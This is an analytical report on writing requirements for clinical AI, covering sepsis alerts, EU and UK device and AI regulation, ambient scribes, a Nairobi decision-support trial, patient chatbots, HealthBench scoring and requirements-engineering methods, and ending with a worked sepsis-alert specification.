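The limit for patient groups will sometimes stop a harmless update. The two models disagree on 12 of the 80 younger patients with sepsis. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either model, the update would break the five-point limit by chance about 7% of the time. With several groups, false stops would be more common. A manufacturer could reduce them by testing on more patients or allowing a larger fall, but a larger fall would let more harmful updates through.

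Other countries are adopting similar plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for such plans. The EU's AI Act also allows changes to a system if the provider specified them and an assessor reviewed them before the system went on sale.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation already applies to medical AI. Under its Rule 11, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a decision based on it could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Read literally, the rule would put many sepsis alerts in class III. EU guidance also considers how directly the output drives care, so a manufacturer may be able to argue for a lower class by describing the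 software's role as less direct. From class IIa upwards, an independent assessor called a notified body must review the product. Much like FDA, the regulation leaves the level of clinical evidence open, and the manufacturer must "specify and justify" it.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include medical devices that contain AI and need a notified body's assessment. Most sepsis alerts will therefore count as high-risk.

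- **Data:** training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. They must also reflect the setting where the system will run.
- **Human oversight:** users must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. Hospitals have to give this task to people with the necessary training and authority.
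- **Performance and monitoring:** the instructions must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The provider also needs a plan for monitoring the system in use.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for one list of systems and 2 August 2028 for another, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, but the list with the earlier date includes systems for triaging emergency patients. A company whose sepsis alert ranks patients in an emergency department should get legal advice on whether it has to be ready by December 2027.

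The duties themselves could also change, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising device law so that the AI Act's requirements would apply to medical devices only indirectly. The postponement does not suspend any part of the Medical Device Regulation.

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply, which are based on older EU rules that let manufacturers place much software in the lowest class and assess it themselves. Since June 2025, manufacturers have also had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale. For NHS systems in England, two safety standards, one for manufacturers and one for hospitals, require each to keep a log of hazards and write a case for why the system is safe. The hospital standard is unusual because it makes the hospital document the risks of its own setting.

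### Should the law set a number?

These laws require manufacturers to write about context, data, performance and human factors, but leave most of the choices open. They are strictest about context, because a product without a clear intended use cannot complete the regulatory process. Performance is the least tightly regulated, since a manufacturer usually proposes its own minimum standard and a reviewer decides whether the reasons for it are good enough.

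The best argument for this flexibility is that a fixed minimum would have different effects in different hospitals. In the test by Wong and colleagues, Epic's model had a PPV of 13% in Michigan and 26% in Oregon at the same 60% sensitivity. A legal minimum PPV of 20% would have forced Michigan to raise its alert threshold and miss more patients, even if its nurses were willing to check the extra alerts. A fixed minimum would also go out of date, since an AUROC requirement based on the first version of Epic's model would be far too easy for the second to meet.

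Industry groups add that badly designed rules could delay useful products. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes this argument about newer systems, whose legal status is less settled, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber represents device manufacturers, among others, but accepts that rules can be too weak as well as too strict.

The case against flexibility is that developers propose their own pass mark and have the most to gain from a low one. The ImmunoScore had to exceed an AUROC of 0.75, but a competitor could justify a different figure, measure or definition of sepsis, and a hospital could not then easily compare the two products. A regulator may see the full reasoning, but hospitals often have only a public summary, which may omit even the sample size. Flexibility also works only if each hospital can set its own minimum, and small independent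 hospitals are the least likely to have the staff for that.

A reasonable compromise would be to standardise how manufacturers measure performance and let each hospital set the minimum it will accept. For sepsis alerts, regulators could require manufacturers to report results under all three common definitions, count unscored patients as missed, give PPV per alert as well as per patient, and include a margin of error for every group. This would take more analysis, but much of it would reuse data manufacturers already need for authorisation. Regulators could still set fixed rules where the right answer does not depend on the ward, such as a ban on including the same patient in both the training and test data.

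## What changes when the system is a general-purpose language model?

A general-purpose language model turns almost any text into more text, so the same model can summarise a consultation, suggest a diagnosis or answer a parent asking whether to call an ambulance. A sepsis alert, by contrast, turns a fixed set of inputs into a score, which the hospital can later compare with what happened to the patient. A hospital typically pays a vendor for access to a language model and adapts it with a *prompt*, a written instruction that accompanies every request.

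All four challenges take a different form. The vendor has not tied the model to one purpose, so the hospital has to choose the context and keep users within it. The hospital does not know what data the vendor trained the model on, so it cannot rule out that the data included published test questions. Performance is harder to define, because two good notes about the same visit may not share any sentences, and someone has to decide what counts as an error before anyone can calculate an error rate. Performance is also harder to monitor, because the vendor can replace the model. Users have more influence on the result, because each words a question differently.

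### Drafting notes from recorded visits

An *ambient scribe* records the conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts a note for the doctor to correct and sign. Unlike dictation software, which only transcribes what the doctor dictates, a scribe also interprets the conversation, so it can omit details, attribute them to the wrong person or invent them, as *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out.

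*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). For two months, 238 physicians in 14 specialties used Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival product called Nabla, or no scribe. Time spent writing each note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and by 18 seconds without a scribe, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Nabla's advantage was statistically significant, but DAX had no clear effect on writing time. Over a day of 20 visits, the 23-second difference saves a doctor less than eight minutes. However, doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, so if the whole saving came from those visits, each one saved about 78 seconds.

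Doctors may overestimate how much time AI scribes save them. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, data from the record system showed that frequent users saved 13.6 minutes of note-writing a day, or a little over an hour a week, while most participants reported saving hours a week outside clinic time. A requirement on time saved should therefore specify measurements from the record system rather than a survey.

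Accuracy is harder to specify. Physicians in the UCLA trial reported that clinically significant errors occurred "occasionally", most often omissions and wrong pronouns, and there was one mild safety event. Some errors are easy to spot. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a Dutch-language cardiology clinic describes how its scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg* ("plant care"). The scribe also drafted the advice "continue chemotherapy" for a cardiologist to sign, because the patient had mentioned cancer treatment. Omissions are more dangerous because a doctor reading the draft sees nothing wrong.

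A study led by the US Veterans Health Administration compared 11 AI scribes with human clinicians on recordings of five simulated visits. According to NEJM Clinician, two of the visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in one both people wore masks. Epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports that the AI scribes' notes scored up to 23 points lower than the clinicians' on a 50-point quality scale. The raters judged unedited drafts, so the notes that doctors sign may be better, but only if the doctors catch the errors.

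A clinic could therefore require this test before it buys an AI scribe: "Two clinicians shall compare drafts with recordings of 100 of the clinic's own visits, including visits with masks, noise and strong accents, and shall count omissions, inventions and wrong attributions separately." The clinic also has to decide how long to keep recordings. Deleting them quickly protects privacy but prevents anyone from checking later what a note left out.

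### Advising clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, where *clinical officers*, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, treat most patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their work during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda's quality team first wrote specifications and acceptance criteria, then revised the design many times.

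Much of that work concerned timing. In the first version, officers had to click a button for advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by that point officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. The current version runs whenever an officer finishes a section of the record. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice that the officer may open, and red for a serious problem that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

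Penda set its alert thresholds in words, through definitions and examples in the prompt, rather than as a number, as in a sepsis alert. Missing vital signs, for instance, trigger a red alert because nobody can make a sound diagnosis without them. Early versions also showed red when the patient's history was incomplete. Those alerts were reasonable, but officers would have had to change their record-keeping too drastically to avoid them, so Penda relaxed the rule. The prompt is therefore part of the specification, and changing one sentence can alter the number of alerts as much as a new numerical threshold would.

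Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians reviewing the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. This result has two weaknesses. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI. The reviewers also judged care from the written record, so if the tool prompted officers to write fuller notes, the reviewers could have found fewer errors without treatment improving to the same extent.

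*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that measured patient outcomes. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

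The adjusted and unadjusted results differ in direction, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of the 353 patients were in the AI group. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. A panel of family physicians did rate the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better, and found no sign that the tool had caused serious harm.

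The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. It judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6%. Staff's failure to act on good advice seems to have limited the tool more than bad advice did.

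Before the trial, Penda audited 100 outputs of the first version. One could not be assessed, and none of the other 99 was unsafe. But if 3% of all outputs were unsafe, a random sample of 99 would still contain no unsafe outputs about 5% of the time (0.97⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a hospital would need to check 299 random outputs and find none unsafe. A requirement such as "the advice shall be safe" should therefore specify the number of cases and who will judge them.

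### Answering patients directly

Patients who use a chatbot have no training to help them recognise a bad answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults. Each received one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose a course of action on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

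| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as people with one, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

The conversations show where the models' advantage disappeared. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. Only about a third of the models' suggestions were correct, and participants often chose badly among them. Wording mattered too. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one received the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down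 in a dark room.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well participants did when using the models. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient, the simulated participants did better than the real ones, and their results correlated only weakly with the real results.

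The participants were not ill, and all three models are now old. Newer models may ask better questions, which is a reason to repeat the test. A hospital could require: "Of 200 adult volunteers who each receive an emergency scenario, at least 90% shall decide to seek emergency care after using the chatbot, and the share shall be higher than among volunteers without it." The numbers are hypothetical. The requirement covers what people decide to do, which a test of the model alone cannot measure.

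### A specification made of yes-or-no criteria

The scenarios in that experiment had agreed answers. To assess free text more generally, developers use *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a good reply should meet. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI developed with 262 physicians from 60 countries. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the replies.

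In effect, each criterion is a small requirement that applies to one conversation. The documentation for the version of HealthBench in Inspect Evals, a UK government software library, gives the example of a woman with type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is afraid of needles and low blood sugar.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | 5 |
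| Explains how to monitor for safety | 7 |
| Responds to the fear of needles | 6 |
| Recommends asking a professional about the dose | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Is too technical | −2 |

Another language model, called the judge, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the total divided by the 22 positive points available. A reply scores 22/22, or 100%, if it meets the first four criteria and neither of the last two.

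Under this scoring, a reply that covers everything but invents a clinical fact gets 14/22 (64%), while one that invents nothing but omits the needles and the advice about the dose gets 12/22 (55%). A hospital that compared only total scores would prefer the reply with the invented fact. It should treat some criteria as absolute limits, so that points earned elsewhere cannot make up for breaking them.

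*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) gives useful rules for writing criteria. A judge must be able to answer each criterion with yes or no. "Correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" is better than "mentions creatinine", because a reply with the wrong value would still meet the second. For decisions that affect safety, at least one criterion should check that the reply contains no dangerous recommendation.

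### What a high score leaves untested

HealthBench scores rose quickly, from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 67.2% for the reasoning version of GPT-5, according to OpenAI. Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored only 13%, according to Inspect Evals. Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria, so a short, correct reply can lose many points, and the physicians' low score does not mean that their replies were mostly wrong.

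Later versions of the scoring correct for length. In June 2026, LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, listed length-adjusted scores of about 32 to 33 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on the 1,000 hardest conversations.

A successor, HealthBench Professional, appeared in April 2026 and covers clinicians' own tasks: consultations, documentation and research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports a score of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 on its own and 43.7 for physicians with unlimited time and web access. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8. OpenAI built both the test and the highest-scoring product. GPT-5.4 scored nearly 11 points higher inside the product than on its own, so a hospital should test the product it will use, because a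 score for the model alone may not apply to it.

The choice of judge can affect the result. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) cites another health benchmark in which replacing the judge moved the pass rates of three of four models by 9 to 22 percentage points. In Penda's first study, the reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians reviewed the visits and 22% when GPT-4.1 did. Before using a model as a judge, a hospital should compare the model's decisions with those of its own clinicians.

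Clinicians also disagree with one another. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgements and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medical question had no settled answer. Test writers can therefore reduce some disagreement by adding the missing facts to a case, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer rubrics made judge models agree more with each other but not with people, so rewording the criteria may achieve less than it appears to.

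A high score also does not show that a reply suits a particular hospital. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for not formally linking its criteria to clinical guidelines or to the strength of the evidence. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts the test for Japan, with clinicians reviewing the changes. A hospital can adapt it on a smaller scale by writing criteria from its own antibiotic policy, referral rules and emergency numbers. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, one conversation with a British participant included both a partial US telephone number and the Australian emergency number.

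### When the model should admit that it does not know

A test that counts only correct answers rewards guessing, since a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". A requirement that the model admit when it doesn't know therefore needs a separate measure, the *guess rate*. This is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer.

Suppose a hospital puts 1,000 questions about drugs to two models.

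| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 700 | 180 | 120 | 60% |
| Model B | 650 | 35 | 315 | 10% |

Model A answers 50 more questions correctly than Model B but also gives 145 more wrong answers. Model B is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a third of the benefit from a correct one (50/145 ≈ 0.34). That is almost certainly true for a question about a child's dose, but it may not be for suggestions that a specialist will check anyway.

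The hospital should pair the limit on the guess rate with a minimum share of correct answers, because a model that declined every question would meet the limit alone. It should also include test questions that nobody could answer from the information given. If asked for a dose without the patient's weight, for example, the model should ask for the weight. Many participants in the experiment by Bean and colleagues left out important facts at first, so a patient-facing chatbot needs a similar requirement: "If the user has not said when a headache began and how severe it is, the system shall ask before it recommends staying at home."

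### Chatbots that disclaim medical use

More than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health questions, according to figures that Borgohain and Mariathas cite. Companies often state that a general chatbot does not provide medical advice, but this disclaimer may not settle whether the product is a medical device. In the EU, a company that disclaims medical use in its terms but advertises help with diagnosis could still be selling a device. The US exemption for decision-support software would not cover a chatbot for patients, because it applies only to software for health professionals.

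A company that never promotes its chatbot for medical purposes can more easily argue that device law does not cover it, even if many people ask the chatbot about their symptoms. Oddly, this means that a sepsis alert for nurses, who can examine the patient, needs authorisation, while a chatbot that gives similar advice to someone alone at home may not.

The legal position can change if a hospital puts the same model on its website to sort patients by urgency, because the hospital has then given it a medical purpose. The hospital should get legal advice before relying on the vendor's disclaimer. Rules also differ between countries. Kenya's device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, even though the tool advises on diagnosis and treatment.

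### What a hospital can demand of a model it did not build

A hospital can control which version of a model it uses and how, though it cannot inspect the training data or stop the vendor from developing new models. The Nairobi trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o with a low randomness setting, a maximum reply length and a version-controlled prompt. The hospital should include all four in its specification, since changing any of them can change the output.

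A vendor may eventually withdraw a fixed version. When Inspect Evals' developers tried to repeat HealthBench results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the March 2025 version was no longer available, so they had to test a later one with the same product name. A contract should therefore require the vendor to announce a withdrawal early enough for the hospital to test the replacement, for example: "The vendor shall keep each version available for at least six months after it announces a successor."

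For those tests, the hospital can use its own recent cases, with patients' identities removed. These cases are unpublished, so they are unlikely to be in the model's training data. Staff should run each case several times and in several wordings, since one good reply does not guarantee another. When the model is updated, they should also compare the old and new versions on the same cases, as they would for a sepsis alert.

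Limits on use need technical controls as well as written rules. Penda removed names and identity numbers before sending records to the model, and officers could reach the tool only through their own login. Even so, a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access. A requirement such as "Only authorised staff shall use the system" therefore needs a test in which someone without permission tries to open it.

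The hospital also needs a log of each input and output, the versions of the model and prompt, and what the user did next. At Penda, the share of visits in which officers' first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the first study, which suggests that officers were learning to avoid the problems. Without version numbers, nobody could distinguish such learning from the effect of a change in the model. The logs contain sensitive information, so the specification should state who may read them and when the hospital will delete them.

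## Which methods for writing these requirements exist, and do they help?

A hospital that wants a sepsis alert could write dozens of requirements like those in the earlier sections and still miss an important one. Researchers have developed several methods to help teams find and record requirements. Some provide diagrams or lists of topics to cover. Others describe good practice or help a team argue that its system is safe.

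### Diagrams of goals, algorithms and data

*Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) summarises GR4ML, a set of diagrams with three views. The business view breaks an organisation's goals down into decisions, then into the questions people have to answer to make those decisions. The analytics view covers the candidate algorithms, the measures for comparing them and qualities such as speed. The data-preparation view shows the source tables and the steps that turn them into input for a model.

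For a sepsis alert, the goal might be earlier treatment, the decision might be whether a nurse should call a doctor now, and the question might be which patients are likely to develop sepsis in the next few hours. Working down from the goal makes a team less likely to build an accurate model that answers a question nobody needs answered.

GR4ML's developers tried it on an existing healthcare analytics product and asked the product's team for written feedback. They concluded that the diagrams could express the product's requirements and had revealed some that the team would otherwise have missed. One idea from the business view was that government health programmes can fail partly because they enrol the wrong doctors. Published research supported this, though the modellers did not know that at the time. Because the product already existed, the team could only guess whether the diagrams would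 have helped them build it sooner.

### A reminder app for people with diabetes

RE4HCAI covers six areas: user needs, model needs, data needs, users' feedback and control over the system, explanations and trust, and what happens when the system is wrong. It draws on guidelines from Google, Microsoft and Apple. A team fills in a table of requirements for each area, then draws a diagram of the result.

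In *Requirements Elicitation and Modelling of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2023) tried the first three areas on a phone app for people with type 2 diabetes. The app uses sensors to predict when someone has been sitting too long and sends a reminder to move. A project manager, a data scientist and a software engineer from the app's team each spent one to two hours going through the table with the researchers.

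The team had never discussed which of the app's two errors was worse. A user who gets a reminder while already walking may get annoyed and stop using the app, but probably won't notice a missed reminder. The project manager therefore wanted few false reminders, which calls for a high PPV. But the data scientist had optimised the model for accuracy, which was misleading because the training data contained far more sitting than standing or walking.

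The sessions also showed that team members knew little about one another's work. The data scientist had found that the model could not distinguish standing from walking with 27 sensor records per example, and had increased the number to 128. The project manager learned of this only from the diagram. At one stage the sensor device sent two records a second to a model trained on 27, which made the predictions wrong. A requirement that live data arrive at the same rate as the training data would have exposed the mismatch before anyone used the app.

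These problems are real, and the method revealed several of them, but the app was too far along for the sessions to prevent them. An ordinary two-hour meeting might have revealed the same disagreements. Only two of the three team members were available for the feedback interviews. No patients took part, even though the judgement that false reminders were worse depended on how patients would react. The three areas that Ahmad and colleagues left out deal most directly with users' trust and control.

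### A list of 59 concerns

PerSpecML is a longer list for any system that contains machine learning. It began as *A Catalogue of Concerns for Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, in which Villamizar, Kalinowski and Lopes listed 45 concerns that a specification might have to cover and discussed them with eight practitioners. The practitioners had not thought about many of these concerns before but considered them relevant. The later version has 59 concerns, grouped into 28 tasks and five perspectives: system objectives, user experience, infrastructure, model and data. For each concern that applies, the team writes a requirement and rates it as desirable, important or essential.

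Some of the concerns are easy to overlook, such as "frequency", which is how often the system interacts with users, and "forcefulness", which is how strongly it pushes them to act on the model's output. A sepsis alert that a nurse has to dismiss is more forceful than a coloured dot on a patient list.

Villamizar and colleagues evaluated the method three times and revised it after each round:

- Sixty-eight people on two courses used it to specify an imaginary system for approving bank loans. On a four-point scale, they rated it 3.7 for usefulness and 3.1 for ease of use.
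- Six practitioners reviewed specifications that the researchers had written for two finished oil-refinery projects. One said that his team had considered forcefulness only late in the project, and that the method would have raised it early.
- Fourteen employees of a Brazilian online retailer specified two real systems from scratch. Thirteen strongly agreed that the method was useful.

The revisions show that a long list can still have serious gaps. The original catalogue mentioned collecting data on performance, but monitoring became a separate concern only after the first evaluation. The catalogue did not include the decline of a model's performance over time until after the third evaluation, when a data scientist at the retailer pointed out that it was missing. A hospital using an earlier version might have launched its alert with no plan for that decline.

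None of the three evaluations involved healthcare, and all of them measured opinions. People on a course run by a method's developers may rate it generously. The retailer's employees had more reason to be critical because they had to use the result. However, the researchers did not report whether the two finished systems worked better because of the method.

### Thirty practices and 117 experts

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023), which RadioVal used to organise its requirements, is specific to healthcare. It sets out 30 practices, of which 23 fall under six principles (fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability) and seven are general. Each practice is rated "recommended" or "highly recommended", with separate ratings for research prototypes and for tools that will be used to treat patients. For example, testing a tool at the hospital that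 will use it is recommended for a prototype and highly recommended for a finished product.

Eighteen experts from five European medical-imaging projects drafted 55 recommendations. A larger group of 72 rated them in a survey, which reduced the list to 22, and later discussion expanded it to 30. Another 44 people from outside the group, including patient advocates and regulatory experts, then gave feedback. In the final vote among 117 experts from 50 countries, fewer than 5% disagreed with any recommendation.

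The vote shows that a wide range of experts accept the practices, but not that following them makes a tool safer. Reaching agreement can also mean dropping stricter proposals. Some experts wanted independent third parties to do clinical evaluations, but the group considered this impractical on a large scale, especially where resources are limited. The concern is reasonable, but developers' own figures can be too optimistic, as Epic's were for the first version of its sepsis model.

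*AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* (Spaanderman, Marzetti and colleagues, 2025) scored 325 published studies against the 30 practices. The studies averaged 5.1 out of 30, and the best scored 11.5. They did worst on traceability, which includes monitoring and regular audits, averaging 0.1 out of 6. These low scores are not evidence against the guideline, because the studies date back to 2008 and most describe early prototypes. By contrast, *Applying AI to Structured Real-World Data for Pharmacovigilance Purposes*, a review of research on drug safety, gave less than half marks to only five of its 36 studies.

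Research on drug safety may be better, but the reviewers may also have applied the practices differently. Three reviewers in the tumour study independently scored the same set of papers, and their agreement (a form of kappa) was 0.68. It rose to 0.92 after they discussed what each practice meant and scored the papers again. The second figure overstates their agreement because they had already seen the papers. Even so, the improvement suggests that a practice such as "define mechanisms for quality control" is too vague to test until a team agrees on what would satisfy it, so a hospital has to turn each practice into a requirement with a numerical target and a test.

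### Arguing that a system is safe

A *safety assurance case* is a written argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting, with evidence for each claim. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) adapts this approach to machine learning. Its six stages run alongside development, and a team can repeat them when a test fails.

Suppose a hospital claims that switching on its sepsis alert will not make staff more likely to overlook a patient. The team might divide this into three smaller claims:

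- Staff screen every patient without a valid score by hand. The evidence is an audit of triage records.
- Nurses stay equally watchful over patients whom the alert does not flag. The evidence is a randomised test on past cases.
- Staff notice when the laboratory data stop arriving. The evidence is a drill in which the IT department disconnects the feed.

If nobody has run the randomised test, readers can see from the argument that the second claim has no support. A list of requirements would show less clearly what depends on that test. But the method works only for dangers that someone has thought of. If the team never considers automation bias, the argument will look complete without the second claim.

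*Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) applies the method to an artificial pancreas, which measures a patient's blood glucose and controls their insulin. A learned model predicts glucose levels, and a separate algorithm uses the predictions to set the dose. The argument focuses on these predictions because one that is too high could lead to the patient receiving too much insulin. It also includes patient profiles, since the same error can be more dangerous for some patients. The paper calls its results preliminary and identifies only one earlier healthcare example of a reusable argument for machine learning. It shows that a team can write such a case for a medical device, but it does not show that writing one prevents harm.

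According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for an emergency braking system, AMLAS requires 34 separate pieces of evidence. This much documentation may be more appropriate for a device that controls insulin than for a tool that drafts appointment letters.

### Which method covers what

| | Context | Data | Performance | Human factors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
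| GR4ML | Organisation's goals and decisions | Tables and preparation steps | Measures and minimum values | Little | Feedback from the team behind one healthcare product |
| RE4HCAI | Users' needs and the system's limits | Collection, quality and fairness | Harm from each kind of error | Three dedicated areas, all untried | Sessions with three people who built a health app |
| PerSpecML | Problem and setting | Sources, quality and labels | Targets and later decline | How often and how forcefully the system prompts users | Opinions of 88 people outside healthcare |
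| FUTURE-AI | Clinical settings and how they differ | Representative data and patient characteristics | Outside tests, local tests and audits | Training, oversight and explanations | Agreement among 117 experts |
| Safety cases | Use and setting stated at the start | Support for each safety claim | Support for each safety claim | Only if the team makes a claim about users | Worked examples |

FUTURE-AI covers the four challenges most evenly, and PerSpecML has the most evidence from people who used it. All five methods give weak guidance on defining the medical condition. FUTURE-AI gives the most, recommending definitions that medical societies have agreed on, but sepsis has three definitions in common use. A team could follow this advice with any of the three and never learn that its model's AUROC ranges from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition.

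The evaluations mostly asked people whether a method was useful. None of those described here compared defects, project costs or patient health with and without the method. The evidence for the Data Requirement Goal Model is also weak, because its developers already knew how their two example projects had turned out. People can find a method useful even when it changes nothing, just as doctors can trust an explanation that does not improve their diagnoses.

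Researchers could run a fairer test inexpensively by giving 20 teams the same brief for a sepsis alert and the same dataset with planted faults, such as patients who never receive a score or scanner data that reveal the hospital. Half the teams would use one of these methods, and the researchers would count how many of the faults each team's specification would catch. Until someone runs such a test, a hospital has little reason to adopt any method in full. It could reasonably use FUTURE-AI as a checklist, add PerSpecML's concerns about frequency and forcefulness, and write a safety case only for the claims that would endanger patients if they were false.

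### An illustration: a specification for one sepsis alert

The following specification is for an invented hospital that, for realism, has the same figures as Michigan in the test by Wong and colleagues. It has about 272 encounters a day, and the system flags 51 patients a day when it catches 60% of the sepsis patients who have a valid score. The performance requirement is a first draft.

| | Requirement | Test |
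|---|---|---|
| Context | The system shall score adults who arrive through the emergency department or enter the hospital directly, except direct psychiatric admissions and emergency patients who go straight to the labour ward. For anyone else it shall display "Not covered: screen by hand" | Enter a dummy patient of each kind, including a 17-year-old, and check the display |
| Outcome definition | An encounter counts as sepsis if version 1.0 of the hospital's Sepsis-3 query selects it, whether or not the system produced a score | Two clinicians review 100 encounters that the query selects and 100 high-scoring ones that it does not, and disagree with the query on no more than ten in each group |
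| Data | The test data shall include at least 93 patients under 34 who had sepsis | Count them before anyone sees the model's results |
| Performance (draft) | The system shall flag at least 50% of patients with sepsis before onset. At least 10% of flagged patients shall have sepsis, and the system shall flag no more than 51 patients a day on average | Run a silent evaluation for 12 months with the threshold fixed in advance |
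| Monitoring | After every 151 patients with sepsis and a valid score, a named doctor shall investigate if the system flagged 80 or fewer | Load 151 dummy cases with 80 flagged, and check that the doctor, or a deputy during leave, receives a notice that day |
| Human use | A nurse shall examine at least 90% of flagged patients within 30 minutes | Run practice alerts by day, at night and at weekends |

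The list of patients in the first row comes from the test by Dutta and colleagues. The figure of 93 gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points for the youngest patients, the group in which Tuttle and colleagues found the lowest sensitivity. The monitoring rule is the earlier one for a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50%. This hospital would apply the rule every two weeks, so it should expect about one needless investigation a year. A 30-minute response leaves time to act, because the median alert came 1.4 hours before the doctor's first order even at the site with the shortest warning. The 50%, the 90% and the limit of ten disagreements are hypothetical.

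The draft performance requirement contains a conflict. In ten days, the hospital would see about 160 patients with sepsis. Of these, 48 would have no valid score because they became septic in their first hour, before a blood count was available. The system would flag 67 of the other 112. That is 42% of all 160, which is 13 patients short of the 50% minimum. The system could not flag more patients to reach the minimum, because it would already be flagging 51 a day, the most that the nurses can examine.

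The doctors might first suggest a lower threshold. To flag 80 patients with sepsis instead of 67, the system might have to flag as many as 800 patients in ten days instead of 510, which would lower its PPV to the 10% minimum. The nurses would then do 290 more examinations to find 13 more patients, or about 22 examinations for each one. Doctors who consider an examination worthwhile at a 10% risk would accept at most ten, so the extra alerts would reduce the net benefit. The system would still meet the 10% minimum, because PPV is calculated over all alerts, including the more accurate existing ones.

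The 48 missed patients without a score have only just arrived, and a triage nurse sees most of them anyway. The hospital could keep its threshold and have triage nurses fill in a short screening score by hand for every new patient until the blood count is ready. To make up the 13 patients, the nurses would have to recognise 27% of the 48, or about 31% to allow for the margin of error in a 12-month test.

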